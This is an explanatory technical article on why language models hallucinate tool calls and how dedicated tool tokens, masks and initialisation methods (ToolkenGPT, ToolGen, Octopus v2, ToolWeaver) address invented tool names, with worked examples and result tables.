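# Dedicated tool tokens as a way to reduce hallucinated tool calls in language models

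## How a language model calls a tool, and how the call goes wrong

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It cannot look up Friday's weather or send an email on its own, so developers connect it to tools, which are outside programs that run when the model writes a request. This request, known as a tool call, consists of the tool's name and the inputs, or arguments, that the tool needs. Most models write both as ordinary text, so they can write the name of a tool that does not exist. Researchers call this a tool hallucination, though they also use the term for several quite different faults. Dedicated tool tokens are one proposed remedy. Each tool gets a single indivisible symbol in the model's vocabulary, and a rule called a mask can limit the model to these symbols when it names a tool. Which faults this can repair depends on how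 a model generates text.

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can generate. *ToolGen* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives tools their own tokens. It starts from Llama-3-8B, an open model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

Inside the model a vector of numbers, the embedding, represents each token. The model takes the embeddings of all the tokens so far, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and ends with another vector, the hidden state, which condenses whatever in the preceding text bears on the next token. The model also stores an output vector for every token in the vocabulary (in some models this is the embedding again, in others a separate vector). Multiplying the hidden state with a token's output vector gives that token's logit, a raw score for how well it would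 fit next. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Suppose a model has just written "get_" and the only continuations with logits high enough to matter are "weather" (5), "forecast" (3) and "temperature" (1). Softmax gives them probabilities of about 87%, 12% and just under 2%.

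The software that runs the model then picks a token, either by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding). It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

The exponential in the formula is never zero, so every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability at every step, even where it would make no sense. Training can therefore make a continuation very improbable, but not impossible.

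### A tool call written as text

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, describe a tool as four things: a name, documentation, a set of parameters and the function that does the work. The name, the documentation and the parameters go into the text that the model reads along with the user's question. The function stays outside. Take a tool called get_weather that needs a city and a date in year-month-day form, and a user who asks on 5 December 2026 whether it will rain in Oslo on Friday. A correct call would look like this:

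```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "date": "2026-12-11"}}
```

The tools page of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside programs, includes a weather tool and a call in nearly the same form (*Tools*, 2026).

The model produces this line as a sequence of tokens like any other, and the surrounding program carries out the call. The program detects the call in the output, splits it into name and arguments, looks up the name in its list of tools, checks the arguments against the tool's required format, and runs the function. It then adds the result, say "light rain, 3 °C", to the text, and the model continues with either an answer for the user or another call.

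Systems respond differently when one of the checks fails. In *ToolRLA* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, the program answers an unrecognised name with an error message that lists the valid names, and the model can read it and try again. About 5% of the worked examples used in the first stage of training show this error and the recovery from it. Model Context Protocol puts an unknown tool among the errors that models are less likely to be able to fix, and lets the developer decide whether the model sees the message. For a date in the wrong format, however, the standard recommends passing the error back to the model so that it can correct the call. An earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2024), grouped invalid arguments with unknown tools.

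### Five failures

The weather example can go wrong in at least five ways. The model may write get_forecast, a sensible name that matches no tool in the pool (the set of tools that exist and may be called in that setting). The lookup then fails and no tool runs.

The model can also name the right tool but write a malformed call. It might leave out a closing bracket, write "town" where the tool requires "city", or give the date as "Friday". Calls that no parser can read seem to be rare once a model has been trained to use tools. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three fine-tuned models on tasks that require several calls, and finds unreadable outputs in none of the examples for one model and in 1% and 2% for the other two. More often, in 7% to 10% of examples, the models produced the right number of calls but with a mismatch in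 them, typically in an argument's value.

A call to the wrong tool is harder to notice when that tool exists. If the pool also contains get_past_weather, which looks up historical records, the model might call it to get next Friday's weather. The name is valid and the arguments have the right form, so the tool runs and returns something, perhaps an empty record or the weather from an earlier December.

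A model sometimes calls a tool when none of the available tools fits the request. For example, a user asks for a train to Oslo when only weather tools are available, and the model calls get_weather. This differs from picking the wrong tool because no available tool is right, so the model should make no call. In the same 2026 comparison, a model that received the request "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" called lawsuit_search, the only available tool that sounded related.

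Finally, a call can be correctly formatted but contain a made-up value. For example, a user asks "Will it rain on Friday?" without naming a city, and the model fills in London. The user then gets an accurate forecast for what may be the wrong city.

Simple code can catch an invented name or a malformed call by comparing the text with a list of valid names and a required format. The other three failures pass every such check, and detecting them requires judging what the user wanted. In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used another language model, GPT-4o, to check whether each tool suited the task and whether each argument had a basis in the user's request. Human reviewers put its accuracy at 92.7%. Changes to the vocabulary have the same limit as simple code. A rule about which names a model may write can address an invented name like get_forecast,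 but it doesn't affect whether the model chooses Oslo or London.

### What researchers count as tool hallucination

Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, offer the broadest of the common definitions. They distinguish four types:

- Type hallucination: the model calls a tool unrelated to the task, or one that does not exist.
- Timing hallucination: the model repeats a call with identical inputs and outputs.
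- Format hallucination: the call is invalid as JSON (the notation in the example above), uses wrong parameter names, omits a required parameter or gives a value of the wrong data type.
- Content hallucination: the model invents an argument's value instead of taking it from the user's request.

This classification covers all five failures, but some share a category. Type hallucination includes both calling an invented tool and calling a tool when none fits, since any available tool is then unrelated to the task. A near miss such as get_past_weather fits this category less well, because that tool is related to a question about the weather. The classification also includes repeated calls, which are not among the five.

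Other papers define hallucination much more narrowly. *Gorilla* (2023), which presents an early model trained to call machine-learning libraries, defines it as a call to an entirely imagined tool and counts an incorrect call to a real tool only as an error. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how well models notice and repair failed calls, also reserves the word for nonexistent tools and lists wrong tools, wrong parameter keys and wrong values separately. *ToolScan* (2024) sorts errors into seven types and uses the term for two of them, invented function names and invented argument names. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), by Yin, Sha and colleagues, includes fabricated tools and the misuse of irrelevant ones, but its review of earlier work also applies the term to incorrect parameters and misread results.

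| Definition | Nonexistent tool | Malformed call | Wrong tool | Call when no tool fits | Invented values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gorilla* | yes | no | no | no | no |
| *CRITICTOOL* | yes | no | no | no | no |
| *ToolScan* | yes | invented argument names only | no | no | no |
| Yin and colleagues | yes | no | if irrelevant | yes | no |
| Xu and colleagues | yes | yes | if unrelated | yes | yes |

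Other papers use "hallucinated" differently. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, describes a taxonomy for web interfaces in which "hallucinated" applies to parameters, and the tool errors are wrong selection and unproductive repetition. *ToolHACE* (2026) is about the answer a model writes after the tool has returned its result.

So a "tool hallucination rate" means little without its definition. Xu and colleagues report a rate of 50.8% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B before applying their training method. The figure covers all four of their types of hallucination, so it does not mean that the model made up half its tool names. It also depends on their benchmark, in which 610 of the 958 tasks are unsolvable by design because the researchers hid a necessary detail or replaced the right tools with unsuitable ones.

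### The nonexistent-tool rate

The nonexistent-tool rate is a narrower measure that isolates the failure tool tokens address. It is the share of generated tool names that match no tool in the pool. If six of 200 generated names are not in the pool, the rate is 3%. *GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for planning sequences of tool calls, defines its "hallucination ratio" the same way. The measure is objective and easy to compute, since a program can look up each name in a list.

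It leaves out the other four failures. A model that responded to every request by calling get_weather for London would score 0%, the best possible score.

The measured rate of invented tool names also depends on which tools the names are checked against. Wang and colleagues gave two comparison models five suitable tools in the prompt, but counted a name as nonexistent only if it was missing from the whole dataset of about 47,000 tools. A model that named a real tool outside those five would not have raised the rate, although the call would count as an invention if only the five were considered.

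The rate also does not distinguish a slip that adds one step from one that ruins the task. An invented name may do little harm if the program replies with a list of valid names. *ToolRLA* reports that invented calls fell from about 8% to under 1% when such replies were combined with a list of tools in every prompt and further training. The figures do not show how much each measure contributed.

The size of the problem depends heavily on the model. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long, realistic tasks, distinguishes calls to nonexistent tools from errors that occur while a tool is running. All the models it tested produced runtime errors, but the leading ones rarely got a tool's name wrong.

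### Why text lets a model invent a name

When a tool name is ordinary text, the model generates it one token at a time. The name get_weather, for example, might be split into "get", "_" and "weather". Each of these tokens has many other uses, and so does "forecast". The list of tools is part of the text the model has read, so it raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others, but the softmax step does not check names against the list. The model can therefore generate get_forecast even when no such tool exists.

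The more pieces a tool name has, the more likely the model is to get it wrong. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of making the name invalid at each piece. A six-piece name then has a 0.98^6, or about 89%, chance of being valid, so about 11% of such names come out invalid. With twelve pieces, about 22% would. Wang and colleagues counted the pieces in each tool name in their dataset and found a wide spread, with some names far longer than the rest.

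The calculation is only an illustration, because the risk varies from piece to piece. Once a model has written "get_wea", the rest of the name is nearly certain. The risk is greatest where several continuations are natural, as "weather" and "forecast" are after "get_". Greedy decoding can still fail there, because the most probable piece may lead to a name that is not on the list.

The wrong piece seems to become probable because of naming conventions the model learned in its original training. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* that models fall back on these conventions when a tool has an unfamiliar name. They tested the idea by renaming the tools. A model proposed 32 names for each tool from its description, and the researchers chose the name most similar to the other proposals, assuming that a model repeats what it knows well. Figlet,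 which turns text into lettering made of keyboard characters, became ascii_converter. With Llama-3.1-8B, renaming reduced calls to plausible but nonexistent tools by 80% on a test of tool selection. It reduced choices of a wrong tool with a similar function by only 24%, which suggests that names were the main cause of the first kind of error and a lesser cause of the second.

The gain was much smaller in longer conversations with a simulated shop customer, where such errors fell from 115 to 98. Renaming makes the valid name the more probable one, but the model still writes it as several tokens, and at each token it can still go wrong and produce a name that isn't on the list.

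## Giving each tool its own token

When get_weather is one token instead of three, the model produces the whole name in a single step, so it cannot start the name correctly and then end it with "forecast". To add such a token, a developer has to enlarge the vocabulary, which normally stays fixed after a model's original training.

### New rows in the output matrix

The output vectors that turn a hidden state into logits sit together in one large table of numbers, the output matrix, with a row for each token. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ToolkenGPT*, appended one more row for each tool. They called the new tokens "toolkens". With the extra rows in place, the softmax runs over words and tools together:

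$$P(t_i \mid t_{<i}) = \operatorname{softmax}\left([W_\nu ; W_\tau]\, h_{i-1}\right)$$

Here $h_{i-1}$ is the hidden state after the preceding tokens, $W_\nu$ is the original matrix, $W_\tau$ holds the tool rows, and the semicolon means stacking the matrices vertically. Hao and colleagues froze all the original weights and trained only the new rows.

A toy example with vectors of two numbers (real models use thousands) shows what the extra rows do. Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1), and the rows are (1, 0) for "rain", (1, 1) for "probably" and (2, 1) for get_weather. Multiplying the hidden state by each row gives logits of 2, 3 and 5, which softmax turns into about 4%, 11% and 84%. Without the tool's row, "probably" would get 73%. Words and tools share one probability distribution, so the model chooses in one step whether to call a tool and which one, even mid-sentence.

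However, the joint softmax doesn't rule out any tokens, so the model can still write a tool's name as ordinary text, such as "get", "_" and "forecast". The surrounding program reacts only to tool tokens, so it won't treat that text as a call, and no tool will run. A mask is also needed to block word tokens where a tool name belongs.

### From the token to a running program

Each token's number is the position of its row in the matrix. If the original vocabulary ends at 128,255, then 128,256 can stand for get_weather, and the program keeps a list that links each tool token's number to a function. The lookup cannot fail as long as that list is up to date. If the developer withdraws a tool but leaves its row in place, the model can still choose it, so a tool token only guarantees that the tool existed when someone added the token.

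Arguments can't each have their own token, because no list could hold every city or date, so in most systems the model writes them as ordinary text. In the running example from Hao and colleagues, a model working out the area of a square has written "the area is" and then picks the token for a squaring function. Generation pauses while the program copies the text so far into a second prompt, which contains several examples of calls to that function, and the model follows their pattern to fill in 16. The function returns 256, the program puts this into the original text, and the model continues with "square feet". The model takes the result as input but never the tool token, so the token needs a row in the output matrix but no input embedding.

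In ToolGen, the program instead fetches a tool's documentation after the model picks that tool's token, adds it to the conversation and prompts the model for the arguments. The token stays in the text the model reads, so it needs an input embedding too.

Some tools need no written arguments. *AGR* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for the video platform Kuaishou in which a tool token triggers a lookup, such as finding the user's location. The system already holds the inputs (the query, the user's data and the part of the answer generated so far). After the lookup, the system discards the tool token and feeds back a single token for the result, such as one for "Beijing". The model cannot malform or invent arguments because it writes none, but this works only for tools whose inputs the system can supply itself.

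Hao and colleagues compared ToolkenGPT with ReAct, a method that explains the tools in the prompt. On school maths problems with four arithmetic functions, the two scored about the same, at 33% and 32%. With 13 functions, ToolkenGPT solved 73% of 68 one-step questions and 15% of 60 multi-step questions, while ReAct solved 57% and 6%. The advantage seems to appear as the number of tools grows. Some of it may come from ToolkenGPT's training examples rather than its tokens, since a prompt has room for only a few examples.

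### Tool tokens on a phone

The Octopus models are small enough to run on a phone, where long prompts are slow to process and drain the battery. The first, which Chen, Li and Ma describe in *Octopus* (2025), was trained on 30,000 function calls in software documentation. It still relied on a search step that put descriptions of likely functions into the prompt. *Octopus v2* (2024) removed this step by giving each function a "functional token", numbered from 0, and adding a row for each token to the output matrix of Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion weights.

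The token numbers don't indicate what the functions do, so the training data include the function descriptions along with requests and calls. After training, the prompt needs only a fixed sentence and the user's request. The model produces a functional token and the arguments, then a special end token, at which the program stops generation.

The Octopus model got 99.5% of calls right on requests for 20 Android functions, such as setting an alarm or taking a photo. The early 2024 version of GPT-4, with all 20 descriptions in its prompt, got 98.6%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 210 requests, in which case the difference would be two answers. Octopus had also trained on 1,000 examples per function, and GPT-4 had not, so comparing their accuracy reveals little about the effect of the tokens. The difference in speed is clearer. Octopus took 0.38 seconds per call, compared with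 13.46 seconds for a version of Llama-7B that had to search for descriptions and read them, although that model is also more than three times as large.

*AgentVocab*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds tokens for stretches of text that recur in tool calls. This makes interactions about a fifth faster at similar task performance. Because the new tokens represent recurring text rather than individual tools, they do not ensure that the model calls a tool that exists.

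### An idea from document search

Documents were given their own tokens before tools were. In *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*, Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022) trained a model to answer a question with the identifier of a document that contains the answer. In one version, each document had its own token, and the output formula was the same as ToolkenGPT's, with documents in place of tools. The model has no separate index, so everything it has learned about the collection is in its weights.

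On the smallest collection, which had 10,000 documents, a base-sized model put the right document first for 33.9% of questions. A dual encoder, which turns questions and documents into vectors and looks for the closest match, did so for 12.4%. Tay and colleagues did not use a mask, but they noted that the output could be restricted to valid identifiers.

They also tried identifiers made of several tokens. One kind was an arbitrary number written digit by digit, which avoids adding a row for each document. Another kind was based on clusters. An algorithm sorts the documents into ten groups by meaning, then keeps splitting each group into ten until no group has more than 100 documents. The digits of the identifier record the document's path through these groups, so similar documents share their first digits and each digit narrows the search.

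Wang and colleagues cite this line of work, generative retrieval, as a motivation for ToolGen, and name ToolkenGPT as the closest earlier method for tools. ToolkenGPT and *Octopus v2* handled at most a few hundred tools. ToolGen handles 46,985, which are the interfaces in ToolBench, a benchmark built on real web services.

### Four identifiers for the same tool

Wang and colleagues compared the single token with three alternatives. Their example is the function Get Video Details from the Youtube Hub collection.

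| Identifier | Example | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One token | a new token labelled "Youtube Hub, Get Video Details" | 1 |
| Digits | 0 0 1 2 8, for the 128th tool in the list | 5 |
| Cluster path | 0 1 2 2 3 3 3 | varies |
| Readable name | get_video_details_for_youtube_hub | varies, sometimes very long |

(They describe the numbers as having five digits but print this example with six.) The cluster path follows the method used for documents, except that sorting continues until every tool is alone in its group. The readable name is ordinary text.

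The comparison measured retrieval. The model read a request and ranked the tools it considered relevant, with all the tools in ToolBench as candidates. The score, NDCG@k, looks at the first k places and gives more credit for a relevant tool near the top:

$$\text{NDCG@}k = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible ranking}}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the tool in place $i$ is relevant and 0 if not. When only one tool is right, putting it first scores 100, second 63 and third 50. ToolBench divides its requests into three groups. I1 requests need a single tool, I2 requests need several from one category, and I3 requests need several that may come from different categories. Each cell below gives the rounded scores for the first one, three and five places.

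| Identifier | I1 | I2 | I3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 87.7 / 88.8 / 91.5 | 83.5 / 86.2 / 88.8 | 79.0 / 79.8 / 84.8 |
| Digits | 83.2 / 85.0 / 88.7 | 79.2 / 79.2 / 83.9 | 71.0 / 74.8 / 83.0 |
| Cluster path | 85.7 / 87.4 / 90.3 | 82.2 / 82.7 / 86.6 | 78.5 / 79.5 / 84.2 |
| Readable name | 89.2 / 91.3 / 93.3 | 83.7 / 84.5 / 88.2 | 82.0 / 78.9 / 85.4 |

Readable names score highest in six of the nine comparisons and single tokens in the other three, with gaps between a quarter of a point and three points. Digits score lowest in all nine. Wang and colleagues attribute the lead of readable names to the model's original training. Words like "video", "details" and "youtube" appeared often in Llama-3's training data, so the name itself carries information about what the tool does. A new token gets its meaning only from its starting vector and later training. The researchers expect the advantage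 of readable names to shrink as that later training grows. When the model had to complete whole tasks, single tokens performed better than readable names.

Readable names can also be ranked wrongly when a mask permits only real tool names. The usual way to find the best name is beam search, which keeps several promising beginnings at each step and ranks the finished names by their average log-probability per token. Wang and colleagues give the example of two music tools whose names both start with the tokens "get", "music" and "from". The first name ends with "usa", to which the model gives a probability of 70%. The second continues with "spain", at 30%, followed by many more words. After "spain", the mask permits only one token at each step, so each of these tokens has a probability of 100% and raises the average. If the three shared tokens also have a probability of 100%, the less likely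 tool ranks first once its name has 14 tokens or more. Giving each tool a single token avoids this problem because all the names then have the same length.

### What 46,985 extra tokens cost

Llama-3-8B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so ToolGen's 46,985 new tokens add about 192 million weights to an embedding matrix. The matrix grows by 37%, since the original vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. The model has separate matrices for input and output tokens, so the total increase is about 385 million weights, or nearly 5% of its original eight billion. ToolkenGPT's 13 maths functions would add only 13 rows of the same width, or about 53,000 weights.

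Adding tool tokens may also weaken a model's command of ordinary language. On six general tests, including science questions and school maths, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 63.8 and ToolGen only 26.9, which Wang and colleagues describe as almost random. When they trained a version with the same enlarged vocabulary on equal parts tool data and general instructions, it averaged 67.4. That is below the 71.7 of Meta's own instruction-trained Llama-3, but it suggests that the drop came mostly from training only on tool data, and that a model can have 47,000 extra tokens without losing its general abilities.

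### Short codes that related tools share

Giving each tool its own token also fails to encode how tools are related. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question "is it a good day to take my kid to the park?", which a good answer would address using both a weather tool and an air-quality tool. In a pool of 47,000 tools, though, any particular pair appears together so rarely in the training data that the model has little chance to learn the connection.

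ToolWeaver writes each tool as a sequence of two codes, each from its own list of 1,024 new tokens. The weather and air-quality tools might share a first code, which then stands for something like outdoor conditions, and differ in the second. The vocabulary grows by 2,048 tokens instead of 46,985. In general, $L$ lists of $K$ codes add $L \times K$ tokens and can label up to $K^L$ tools, so two lists of 1,024 can label about 1.05 million.

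A separate model turns the name and description in each tool's documentation into a vector, which a method called residual quantisation then breaks into codes. Each list has its own set of reference vectors. The method finds the vector in the first list closest to the tool's vector, records its number as the first code and subtracts it. It then repeats this with the remainder and the second list. The first code captures the tool's broad purpose, and the second captures what sets it apart. For example, if a tool's vector is (5, 2) and the closest reference vector in the first list is (4, 3), the remainder is (1, −1), and the second code is the number of the vector in the second list closest to that remainder.

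Two tools can be useful together even if their descriptions have little in common. Fang and colleagues therefore count how often tools appear together in recorded tasks and compute a similarity for each pair:

$$A_{uv} = \frac{C_{uv}}{\sqrt{C_{uu}\, C_{vv}}}$$

Here $C_{uv}$ is the number of times tools $u$ and $v$ appear together, and $C_{uu}$ and $C_{vv}$ are the number of times each appears in total. If one tool appears 100 times, another appears 25 times, and they appear together 20 times, their score is 20/50 = 0.4. While the method learns its reference vectors, a penalty pulls similar tools towards each other, more strongly for pairs with higher scores. Some of the resulting groups are easy to recognise. For example, one first code covers 97 functions for the video game *Guild Wars 2*, and another covers 92 for the Billboard music charts.

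Two tools may end up with the same pair of codes, so that the lookup no longer leads to a single program. Such collisions cannot happen when each tool has its own token. To make them rarer, Fang and colleagues spread the tools as evenly as possible over the second list.

The test compared ToolWeaver with the published ToolGen model, both built on Llama-3-8B. The table shows each model's retrieval score for the top-ranked result and the percentage of solvable tasks it completed.

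| Requests | Retrieval: ToolGen | Retrieval: ToolWeaver | Tasks: ToolGen | Tasks: ToolWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 88.50 | 91.16 | 52.97 | 53.17 |
| I2 | 84.00 | 89.76 | 45.13 | 44.03 |
| I3 | 81.00 | 88.00 | 36.34 | 52.19 |

The retrieval gain is largest when a request needs tools from different categories, as expected if shared codes help the model combine them. The gain also mostly appears across four sizes of another model, Qwen-2.5, although ToolGen still scores slightly higher there on I1 requests when the score counts the top five results.

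The two systems are about equal on whole tasks except on I3, where the 16-point lead calls for some caution. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 61 tasks, so 16 points is about ten tasks. Wang and colleagues had also reported a higher figure for ToolGen on I3, 47.54, under a different evaluation set-up.

Splitting a tool into several tokens doesn't help by itself. Fang and colleagues found that plain cluster paths did worse than single tokens on whole tasks in all three groups. The information in the codes appears to matter more than their number. Longer sequences also give the model more chances to make a mistake. Retrieval improved up to four codes per tool but was worse at six.

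ToolWeaver harmed the model's ordinary language ability less than ToolGen did. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts normal text (a perplexity of 6 is about equivalent to choosing among six equally likely tokens). Perplexity rose from 6.3 for the original Llama-3-8B to 25.4 for ToolWeaver and 104.5 for ToolGen. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of new tokens. But the two models were also trained differently, and ToolGen's recovery when general instructions were included in the training mix suggests that training is a large part of the cause.

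The memory saving is clearer. Peak memory use was 15.77 GB for ToolGen and 15.08 GB for ToolWeaver, and the difference is almost exactly what 45,000 fewer rows in two matrices should save at two bytes per number. ToolWeaver took longer to name a tool, 128 milliseconds against 108, because it generates an extra token. The additional 20 milliseconds hardly matter when a web service may take a second to respond.

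The more serious drawback is that a tool name again consists of more than one token. Only about one in 22 of the 1.05 million possible pairs of codes belongs to a tool. After writing a valid first code, a model can add a second that no tool in that group has, and so name a tool that doesn't exist, as with get_forecast.

*Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) describes a document search system that limits each step to the codes for that position. With ToolWeaver's lists, this simple mask would still allow every unassigned pair. Fang and colleagues instead use a trie, a tree of all permitted sequences, so that after the first code the model can choose only a second code that completes a real tool.

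A trie keeps the pair of codes valid, but the search can still drop the correct first code. *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (2026) points out that in document retrieval, dropping a first code also drops everything beneath it. In ToolWeaver, that removes about 46 tools on average, and the second step cannot recover the right tool if it is among them.

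## Initialising a tool token from the tool's name and description

Each new token needs a vector of numbers before the model can run, whether a tool gets its own token or a pair of shared codes. Training later adjusts these numbers, but their initial values determine how the model treats the tool at first and how much training has to correct.

### Random numbers and the average word

The simplest way to initialise a tool token's row is with random numbers. In the earlier toy example, the hidden state was (2, 1), the words "rain" and "probably" had logits of 2 and 3, and a row of (2, 1) gave get_weather a logit of 5. A random row of (3, 2) would instead give get_weather a logit of 8 and 99% of the probability, while a random row of (−2, −1) would give it a logit of −5 and about 0.02% of the probability.

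A random row also contains no information about the tool's purpose, so a question about rain is as likely to favour a currency converter as get_weather. ToolGen adds 46,985 rows at once. If these were random, some would probably get a high logit by chance at almost any step. In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) report that poor initialisation of new tokens in general makes logits unstable, and that early training then goes into repairing the new vectors instead of learning the task.

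John Hewitt proposed a safer start in 2021, which according to Joshi and colleagues is now the default in Transformers, a widely used software library. Each new token gets the average of all existing vectors, plus a tiny random variation. Its logit is then roughly the average of all existing logits. The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, so a new token gets no more probability than an average existing one. If a vocabulary of $n$ tokens gains $m$ new ones, this limits their combined probability:

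$$\text{share of the new tokens} \le \frac{m}{n+m}$$

With ToolGen's numbers, the limit is about 27%. The actual share would usually be far smaller because a few likely words have logits well above the average.

This initialisation prevents extreme logits, but it gives every tool token the same vector. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) adds Amharic and Tigrinya tokens in this way, and only further training separates them. Until the tool tokens are trained, a question about rain would give get_weather and the currency converter the same logit.

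### Averaging the pieces of the name

Wang and colleagues use the tool's name instead. They average the embeddings of the pieces into which the original vocabulary splits it:

$$e_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e(s_j)$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the pieces of the name and $e(s_j)$ is the embedding of piece $j$. Suppose "get" has the vector (1, 0, 2), "_" has (0, 1, 1) and "weather" has (5, 2, 0). The three add up to (6, 3, 3), so the token for get_weather starts at their average, (2, 1, 1).

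The same averaging works for the output vectors. If these have the same values as the input vectors and the hidden state after a question about rain is (1, 2, 0), the three pieces have logits of 1, 2 and 9, and the new token's logit is their average, 4. For a tool called get_currency, with (−1, 0, 3) for "currency", the logit would be about 0.7. The weather tool therefore gets the higher logit before the model has had any training on it.

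In this example, "Get" and "_" make up two thirds of the pieces in each name, which dilutes the informative piece and makes the two tools' starting vectors more similar. Averaging also ignores order, so a tool called Text_to_Image would start with the same vector as GRAFT's Image_to_Text if both names split into the same pieces. Averaging a whole description would add information, but also many words that most descriptions share.

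Averaging is practical because, as *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) points out, a new token that splits into known tokens never needs a randomly initialised row. If a model uses one matrix for both input and output, a single average sets both vectors. Otherwise, each matrix needs its own average.

Wang and colleagues treat the average only as a starting point. They write that the model "still lacks any knowledge of the tools" at this stage, and they then train it on the tools' documentation. A name like "Get Video Details" suggests a purpose but doesn't specify which details the function returns.

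In their GRAFT paper, Gao and colleagues say only that they initialise each tool token from the tool's "textual metadata", a term that covers its name and description. They don't specify which of these they use, whether they average the pieces, or whether they initialise the input vector, the output vector or both. Their ablations, which test a system by removing one part at a time, all concern later training, so how much the metadata contributes is unknown.

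### Keeping the learned vector near the name

The most direct test on tools is *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It builds on ToolkenGPT, which freezes the model and trains only the tool rows. Li, Liu and colleagues start each row at a "prior" vector built from the tool's name or description, and add a penalty that keeps the row near that prior during training.

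If the name is a single token, such as "add", the prior is a copy of that token's vector. For longer names, the paper compares two ways of combining the pieces. Average pooling is the method described above. Max pooling takes the largest value at each position, so the three pieces of get_weather would give (5, 2, 2) instead of (2, 1, 1). The first two numbers come from "weather" and the last from "get". Max-pooled values also tend to grow as names get longer, because each is the largest of more numbers.

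Training then minimises the following quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \left\lVert W_\tau - W_\tau^0 \right\rVert^2$$

The prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts the right tokens in the training examples. $W_\tau$ holds the current tool rows, $W_\tau^0$ holds the priors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has moved get_weather from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 3, 1), the squared distance is 4, and a $\lambda$ of 0.01 adds 0.04 to the loss. A large $\lambda$ keeps a tool's row close to its name-based prior even when a different row would fit the examples better. If $\lambda$ is tiny, the prior is little more than a better starting point. *LGSE* (2026), a method for adapting models to languages with little training text, combines averaged word parts with a nearly identical penalty.

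Li and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with LLaMA2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights:

- GSM8K-XL has 568 school maths problems with enlarged numbers, and its tools are the four arithmetic operations.
- FuncQA is the set of one-step and multi-step maths questions with 13 functions on which Hao and colleagues had tested ToolkenGPT.
- KAMEL asks factual questions and treats each of 234 relations in the database Wikidata, such as "winner of", as a tool.
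- VirtualHome asks for plans for household tasks, with 58 tokens for actions, objects and the end of the plan.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for VirtualHome, the percentage of plans that reach the right final state. The prompting method for the maths questions is ReAct. For VirtualHome, the prompt contains a list of actions and three worked examples.

| Test | Model | Prompting | ToolkenGPT | Li and colleagues |
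|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-XL | 7B | 14.61 | 13.97 | 15.49 |
| GSM8K-XL | 13B | 25.17 | 21.65 | 28.52 |
| GSM8K-XL | 70B | 51.23 | 47.89 | 54.22 |
| FuncQA, one step | 70B | 38 | 60 | 65 |
| FuncQA, several steps | 70B | 17.6 | 14.7 | 16.2 |
| VirtualHome | 13B | 24 | 68 | 72 |
| VirtualHome | 70B | 34 | 76 | 78 |

The new method beats ToolkenGPT in every row. The clearest gains are on GSM8K-XL, where the two larger models each improve by 6 to 7 points, or nearly 40 problems. The other gains amount to very few cases, with about three more one-step questions and one more multi-step question correct on FuncQA, and one or two more of the 50 household tasks completed. On KAMEL, Li and colleagues report gains of about 3 points or more with both larger models, whether the questions involve 30, 60, 100 or all 234 tools.

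The tool's name itself contributes much less to this improvement than the design suggests. In one ablation on GSM8K-XL, the researchers initialised the tokens for the four arithmetic tools with the irrelevant words "one", "two", "three" and "four". The 70B model scored 45.26% with these words and 46.83% with the tools' names, a difference of nine problems. The 13B model scored 23.06% and 23.24%, a difference of one problem.

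The penalty seems to matter more. At a $\lambda$ of 0.000001, where the penalty has almost no effect, the 13B and 70B models scored 22.53% and 49.82% on GSM8K-XL, only 1 to 2 points above ToolkenGPT. At 0.01, they reached the 28.52% and 54.22% in the table. It isn't clear whether the penalty helps because names are good anchors or because any anchor stops the rows from overfitting. Pulling the rows just as strongly towards irrelevant words would distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't give the penalty strength for their test with number words.

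The best strength also depends on the task. On one-step FuncQA questions, the 70B model scored 65% at a $\lambda$ of 0.001 but 55% at 0.02, which is below ToolkenGPT's score. The results in the table match the best or second-best setting that the researchers tried. If they used the test questions to choose it, the table somewhat overstates the gains.

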